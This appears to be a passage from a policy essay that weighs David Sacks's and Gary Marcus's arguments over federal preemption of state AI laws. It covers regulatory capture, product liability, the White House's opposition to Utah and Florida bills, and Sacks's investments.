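The worry still has some merit. If lending software approves one group less often than another, the lender may have to change how the software scores people to narrow the gap, and that can make its predictions less accurate. Trump's order called this forcing models to "produce false results". That is too strong, because a credit score is only a forecast, and removing a biased input may make it more accurate. Colorado has since dropped the discrimination duties, so Sacks no longer has his best example. He also named California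 and Illinois as states trying to penalize algorithmic discrimination, but the argument doesn't apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risk.

Sacks used the same fear to try to win over Republican governors. He wrote that red states could pass laws against anti-conservative bias, but that these would have "limited effectiveness" while California has the most market power. He told Hewitt that Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 53, had 17 more bills ready. He called Trump "the only elected official in America who can protect the red states".

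The point about market power is sound, and it's the most democratic part of his case, because people in Ohio can't vote out California's legislators. But it is in tension with the patchwork argument, because if everybody follows California, companies have one demanding standard to meet, not fifty contradictory ones. Both could be true if California sets the standard for frontier models while states diverge on hiring or chatbots, but Sacks doesn't separate the two. A federal rulebook would also pass to later administrations, and MRC Free Speech America, which is sympathetic to Sacks, noted that some states fear a Democratic one could turn it against conservatives.

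### China

In the interview, Sacks described technology races as contests between ecosystems. Developers write software for the most popular platform, their software attracts more users, and the platform becomes hard to leave. On this view, state rules that slow American startups could hurt the United States in its race with China, because fewer people would build on American platforms and the world might settle on Chinese ones.

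Each step is possible, but the argument works only if the first effect is large, and Sacks mentioned no American company that a state law had slowed. In the same conversation he defended letting China buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which he called "lagging", arguing that the sales would take revenue from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. The supply of chips seems likely to matter far more to the race than whether OpenAI files a safety report in California. The China argument is a reason to avoid expensive rules from any government, but it gives no particular reason to remove rules that cost companies little.

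### The four Cs and the "amnesty"

Sacks denied in the post that he was proposing an "AI amnesty" or "AI moratorium", as quoted in *AI preemption won't apply to state laws on child safety*. He answered critics on child safety, communities, creators and censorship, and added a fifth C, "competitiveness", according to Webull. He said that states could still protect children, that no community would have to accept a data center, that copyright would stay a federal matter, and that a national standard would do more than the states could to keep models free of political bias.

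The framework that the White House (2026) released in March keeps some of these promises. States would keep their zoning powers and their general laws protecting children, and Congress would require AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use them. The administration thinks training on copyrighted works is legal but would let the courts decide. Congress would also bar federal officials from pressuring AI companies over political content. The Foundation for American Innovation, which assessed the framework favorably in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), saw some irony in this, because the government was in court with Anthropic that same week over what the think tank considered flagrant pressure on a company.

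Much depends on the exemption for "generally applicable" laws. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, discusses the hard case of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means. A judge who looked only at the wording would probably call the act generally applicable, because it doesn't single out AI. But it would look like an AI law to a judge who considered why Tennessee passed it in 2024, which was AI voice cloning, or whom it burdens, which is mostly companies with voice-cloning software. Bullock found no precedent that settles the question and expects courts to disagree. The promise to creators could therefore fail for the musicians it was meant to reassure, unless Congress named such laws in the exemption or passed the federal protection for voices and likenesses that the framework suggests.

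The framework comes close to an amnesty for frontier developers, though not for companies that defraud customers or break ordinary child-protection law. States could not regulate the development of models, Congress would create no new AI regulator, and the framework has no transparency or testing requirements for frontier companies, an omission that the Foundation for American Innovation also regretted. In that area it resembles the 2025 moratorium without an end date. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reports that Sacks praised the idea of such a ban publicly and privately, and on *All-In* he called the moratorium "well-intentioned" even after the Senate had removed it.

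### Utah and Florida

Two months after the "One Rulebook" post, the White House was working against Republican state bills that included protections for children. One was Utah's HB 286, which would have required frontier companies to publish plans for catastrophic risks and for the safety of children using their chatbots, and would have protected whistleblowers. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable". According to an unnamed source in Axios' February *Scoop* (2026), officials had also urged the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, to drop it and proposed no changes that would make it acceptable. The bill died. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay, who campaigned for the bill, blamed the memo.

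The Daily Signal's *White House Takes Stand Against DeSantis AI Bill* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had contacted Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which included parental controls. Perez said he shared the White House's view and never brought the bill to a vote. But according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*, a source close to the House leadership said Perez had already opposed the bill, so the contact may have made no difference.

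None of this reporting shows that Sacks himself lobbied anyone. Axios's *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) reported that advocates in Utah put up billboards telling him to "stay away from our AI transparency bills". Model Republic treats the lobbying campaign as his, which is a reasonable inference about the policy because he was its main advocate in the White House. Sacks is not known to have denied lobbying, and the White House did not answer Axios's requests for comment on the Utah memo.

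Defenders of the White House have a partial answer on Utah. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a partisan attack on the bill's supporters, argues that HB 286 was really a law for frontier developers, with child safety added for show. The bill did copy much of SB 53, and Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) found that narrower Utah bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes were still advancing. But if the frontier provisions were the problem, the White House could have asked Fiefia to cut them and keep the section on children. In Tennessee, a Republican sponsor did amend a similar bill at the White House's suggestion, according to Axios' April *Scoop* (2026). Sacks had said of child safety, "We're not pushing back on that", but in Utah the administration he worked for did push back on it.

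### Product liability

In September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a coordinated slowdown, Sacks replied that they could slow down whenever they liked, and that product liability and market pressure already gave them reason to be careful, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He rejected an approval process that would replace liability. According to a Chinese summary of his Bloomberg interview, 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, that AI companies must answer for unsafe products. He also went beyond the March framework by accepting some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were independent.

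Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer for harm from a defective product, which gives companies a reason to prevent injuries. In the United States it is mostly state law, developed by state courts. So the restraint Sacks prefers also varies across fifty states, each with its own juries. He could answer that carmakers already operate under these differing rules, and that liability law doesn't single out AI. But if companies can manage fifty liability regimes, the number of regimes can't be the main problem with state AI laws, and Sacks would have to show what is wrong with their content.

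This view at first seems mostly compatible with the White House framework. The framework's warning against "open-ended liability" appears in the section on children and concerns standards that Congress itself might set. Another section keeps generally applicable state law, which should include ordinary product liability. But the view conflicts with the framework's rule that states may not "penalize" developers for other people's lawbreaking.

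Suppose a chatbot helps a man plan a bombing because the developer's safeguards were careless, and the victims' families sue the developer. Their suit can go ahead if "penalize" covers only fines and prosecutions, but the framework would block it if the word also covers damages, as Just Security reads it. Developers would then escape liability in one of the cases where their carelessness could do the most harm. A suit over a user's suicide would be less likely to be blocked, since it need not involve anyone else's crime.

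Those suits may fail if courts accept the argument AI companies are making in pending cases, that a chatbot is a service and not a product, so product liability doesn't apply. A state could then pass a statute declaring that AI models are products, but the framework might preempt it because it would single out AI. The EU avoids this problem by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes. Congress could do the same, and Sacks should support that if he meant what he said in September.

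Even then, liability would work poorly against the largest risks. A company can't pay out more than it and its insurers have, so beyond that point a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. This is one reason Marcus is interested in checking models before release.

### The argument on X

The two men came closest to arguing directly in June 2026. On 5 June, Sacks blamed the heads of the AI labs for public support for Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take a 50% stake in AI companies. He wrote that their predictions of mass job losses had damaged public trust and that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Leopard Is Eating David Sacks's Face* (2026). That month he also tied warnings of catastrophe to government control, and Marcus called the label "doomerism" propaganda. Marcus had a point, because labelling people who worry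 doesn't address their worries. But his complaint doesn't address the possibility that a government could misuse power over AI even if every warning were true.

In another exchange, Sacks asked how anyone would stop governments from using sweeping powers over AI, gained in the name of safety, to censor and surveil citizens. Marcus replied that these were "interesting points" but that Sacks arguably had the solution "exactly backwards", because unelected companies already hold that power. He added that the country was even punishing companies for refusing to help with government surveillance. That example supports Sacks's argument at least as much as Marcus's, since the government is doing the punishing. No known reply from Sacks, on this or on preemption, mentions Marcus by name.

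## Which side's charge of regulatory capture holds up?

Marcus has better evidence for his charge than Sacks has for his, though neither has proven capture. AI companies lobbied for preemption, and the White House took it up with an AI investor as its main advocate. But the companies got much less than they asked for, and it's hard to show how much the public lost. Sacks is right that requiring approval before release could protect the largest developers from new rivals. He has much less evidence that Anthropic, the company he accuses, is seeking that protection.

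### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. If a city limits the number of taxi licenses, for example, the people who already hold one can charge more. Later scholars, including the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, extended the idea to industries that weaken or block regulation. A factory owner who talks the government out of safety inspections also gains at the public's expense.

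*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, covers both kinds. It defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. An accuser therefore has to show that the industry influenced policymakers, that this shifted the policy in the industry's favor, and that the public is worse off as a result. Lobbying alone doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a bad policy that officials would have chosen anyway.

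Harm to the public is the hardest part to show, because people disagree about what AI policy is for. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who named 14 goals for it, including preventing harm, innovation and competitiveness. Someone who cares most about innovation may think preemption serves the public well. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy yet. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. But the researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, and they might have heard more concern about barriers to entry if they had interviewed more people from startups.

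### The industry's campaign

In *Mayday* (November 2025), Marcus described the White House as "clearly now tight with big tech". When Trump signed the executive order the next month, Marcus wrote that big tech companies were "about the only people who did want" it. He doesn't use the term "regulatory capture" in either post, and no known post of his applies it to Sacks. But he describes something close to the kind of capture Carpenter studied, in which an industry gets too little regulation.

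The industry wanted preemption. The 2025 moratorium was a top priority for Meta and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, Bloomberg Government reported that June. A Microsoft vice president warned of "50 conflicting approaches", but companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, says that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for the measure that became Trump's order.

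Marcus exaggerates when he says almost nobody else wanted preemption. Cruz and Colorado's Democratic governor both supported it. Andreessen Horowitz claims to speak for "Little Tech", meaning startups, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of state laws "a startup killer". The firm makes money when its startups do, so this is industry lobbying too, but the lobbying doesn't come only from big tech.

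In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz promised to support like-minded candidates and oppose any who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm has since helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes candidates who favor strict state AI laws. Anthropic has funded a group on the other side. The donations are good evidence of what each company wants, but weaker evidence that it got its way. The moratorium, for example, failed despite the industry's support.

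### Sacks's investments

As an ally inside the White House who shared the industry's views, Sacks was more valuable to it than a lobbyist. Michigan Public reported that he and Craft Ventures also kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances unless the White House waives the restriction, as it did for Sacks. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waiver documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis.

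Sacks's temporary status added to the concern because it let him keep working for Craft Ventures while he served. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight lawmakers asked whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit. They noted that the administration was on its 167th business day, but they didn't know how many of those days he had worked. Craft Ventures had said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

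Sacks answered on *All-In* that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars "at a substantial cost to my net worth". Government memos support his account of the sales. He and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Fortune (2025). Axios (2025) reported he was also getting rid of his stakes in xAI, Meta and similar companies. He says the Office of Government Ethics approved his waivers and found no conflict of interest. But a waiver permits an official to work on something despite having a financial interest in it, so it is a poor defense against the charge that he stood to gain, even if it is a good one against the charge that he broke the rules.

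In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025) defends Sacks on other grounds. She thinks that a man worth an estimated $2 billion is unlikely to have taken an unpaid job for the money, and that the government needs people who understand the industry. She also grants that Sacks and his friends will naturally benefit from the administration's AI policies if he does the job well. Sacks told her that think-tank intellectuals "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works".

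Sacks may be right about that, and he is probably sincere, but sincere officials can still be captured. Wei and colleagues describe "cultural capture", in which officials favor an industry because they share its assumptions, friends and background. The term fits Sacks's position well, but it makes cause and effect hard to separate. If he would have favored preemption without hearing from any lobbyist, then the lobbying didn't change his mind, and the industry succeeded because one of its own had the job.

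How much power Sacks had is also in dispute. The Verge Today reported that the leaked draft of the order required the departments that were to punish states to coordinate with Sacks, and left out the White House science office. The signed version gave the science adviser a role, but Sacks still had "extraordinary power" to determine which state laws came under attack, according to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center. That overstates the power the text gives him, since the attorney general decides whom to sue, though in practice an adviser the president listens to may not need formal authority.

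### The bailout suspicion

Marcus's most serious suggestion about Sacks concerns public money. On 24 November 2025, Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to use AI in science. In *Has the bailout of generative AI already begun?*, Marcus repeated an investor friend's story that when the chipmaker Nvidia is about to miss its quarterly target, its chief executive calls Sacks, who gets the government to order chips that go into a warehouse. Marcus wrote that he could not "confirm or deny that actually happened" and that his friend might have been kidding. His own claim was that the program seemed to involve buying a lot of chips from AI companies, many of which were losing money.

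Marcus also found the timing suspicious. Sacks had ruled out a federal bailout for AI on 6 November, but he seemed to change his mind on 24 November, hours before the Genesis announcement. Marcus quotes the later post as "we can't afford to [let this all crash]", but he added the words in brackets. According to Michigan Public, Sacks wrote that a reversal "would risk recession" and "We can't afford to go backwards." Someone could use that warning to argue for a bailout, but Sacks didn't ask for one.

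Buying chips is a bailout only if the government overpays, or buys what it doesn't need, to keep the seller afloat. Marcus had no evidence of either and left the question open. There is some reason to watch Sacks on this, because in 2023 he was one of the most vocal advocates of a government rescue of Silicon Valley Bank. But both men oppose bailouts in principle. Sacks wrote that if one leading AI lab failed, others would take its place, and Marcus has criticized "safety-net socialism" for overextended companies.

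### After Sacks left the White House

Within two months of Sacks's departure in March 2026, officials had drafted an order on testing AI models, under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Sacks may have been holding the idea back, but Anthropic had also just revealed Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company limited its release. That would have worried officials whoever was advising them.

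The next few days are better evidence of Sacks's influence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks attended official briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. On 21 May, the day of the planned signing, he called Trump to object, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump postponed the signing while technology executives were already traveling to the ceremony. In *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*, the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, quoted his complaint about policy set by "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last".

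Few lobbyists could do that, and Sacks no longer held the office that had given him his influence over AI policy. But the victory was small, because Trump signed a testing order twelve days later anyway, though it was voluntary and Marcus thought it too weak. The industry was also divided over the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run competing developers, opposed it. If this was regulatory capture, some AI companies achieved it against the wishes of others.

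It is less clear whether the public lost much from any of this. Congress never passed preemption, and the December order has not voided any state law. The defeat of Utah's HB 286 is a better example of a loss, but there is no public evidence that a company asked for the White House memo against it. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a regulatory debate continues, and Marcus's charge is open to that objection.

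### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks made his own charge on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was alleging Stigler's kind of capture: a rich company frightens the public, the government responds with strict rules, and smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

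Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

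The claim about the "frenzy" is implausible. Many of that year's state AI bills concerned subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, in which Anthropic had little at stake. Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53, but that law mostly spares startups, so it would be an odd choice for a company trying to burden them.

Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* made the same accusation against Sacks, a venture capitalist making AI policy. Three weeks after his post, he appeared on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, in an episode that the firm's *David Sacks* (2025) advertised as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook". Wei and colleagues had already listed the firm among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, though such accusations can still be true.

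Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought it "convenient" for people who want faster AI development to treat safety talk as a commercial tactic. In March 2026, Sacks said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", but allowed that its reasons might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). This softened his earlier position on the company's motive, because "fear-mongering" implies bad faith. It doesn't weaken the economic argument, since a company can sincerely ask for rules that happen to entrench it.

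### A "DMV for AI"

The economic argument came up again in August 2026. On *All-In*, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and a secondhand account is poor evidence of a company's strategy. Amodei answered the broader criticism in a post on X. Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said that China would accept no such constraint (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

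Suppose that approval for a frontier model cost $20 million in tests and paperwork. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of that revenue to get one model approved. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year that August, would spend about 0.03%. The delay could hurt a newcomer more than the expense, because a company with nothing to sell would have to pay its staff out of investors' money during the review, while Anthropic would go on selling its current models. Marcus and his co-authors accepted this part of the argument in their Fortune essay.

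Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. Given these exemptions, Sacks's charge doesn't hold for startups. It is stronger for a company that has just grown past the threshold, which would owe the same $20 million as Anthropic and is more likely than a startup to become a serious rival. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by scaling fees to revenue and setting deadlines for the agency.

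Kahn sides with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But restaurants don't need an inspector's approval for every new dish, so the comparison supports ordinary safety regulation better than approval of each model. Sacks's comparison to the DMV doesn't fully support his case either, because the DMV is slow but licenses nearly everybody who can drive.

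An approval agency might also come to depend on the companies it supervises. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know they lack expertise seek advice from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in what they recommend. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, hospitals, universities and others whose income AI threatens would also press a central regulator to protect them, a danger Sacks rarely mentions.

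These are good reasons to be careful about compulsory approval, but they may matter less at the frontier than Sacks suggests. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. A company that can raise a billion dollars for computing can find another $20 million for tests. A small company adapting somebody else's open model might not be able to, so these reasons matter much more if such companies would need approval too.

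Sacks's charge also lacks a policy outcome, because Washington has no general system of compulsory approval. The closest thing to one in the spring of 2026 was the White House's informal control over Anthropic's Mythos model. According to press reports that Kahn cites, officials stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but did not apply the same scrutiny to GPT-5.5, an almost equally capable model from OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival.
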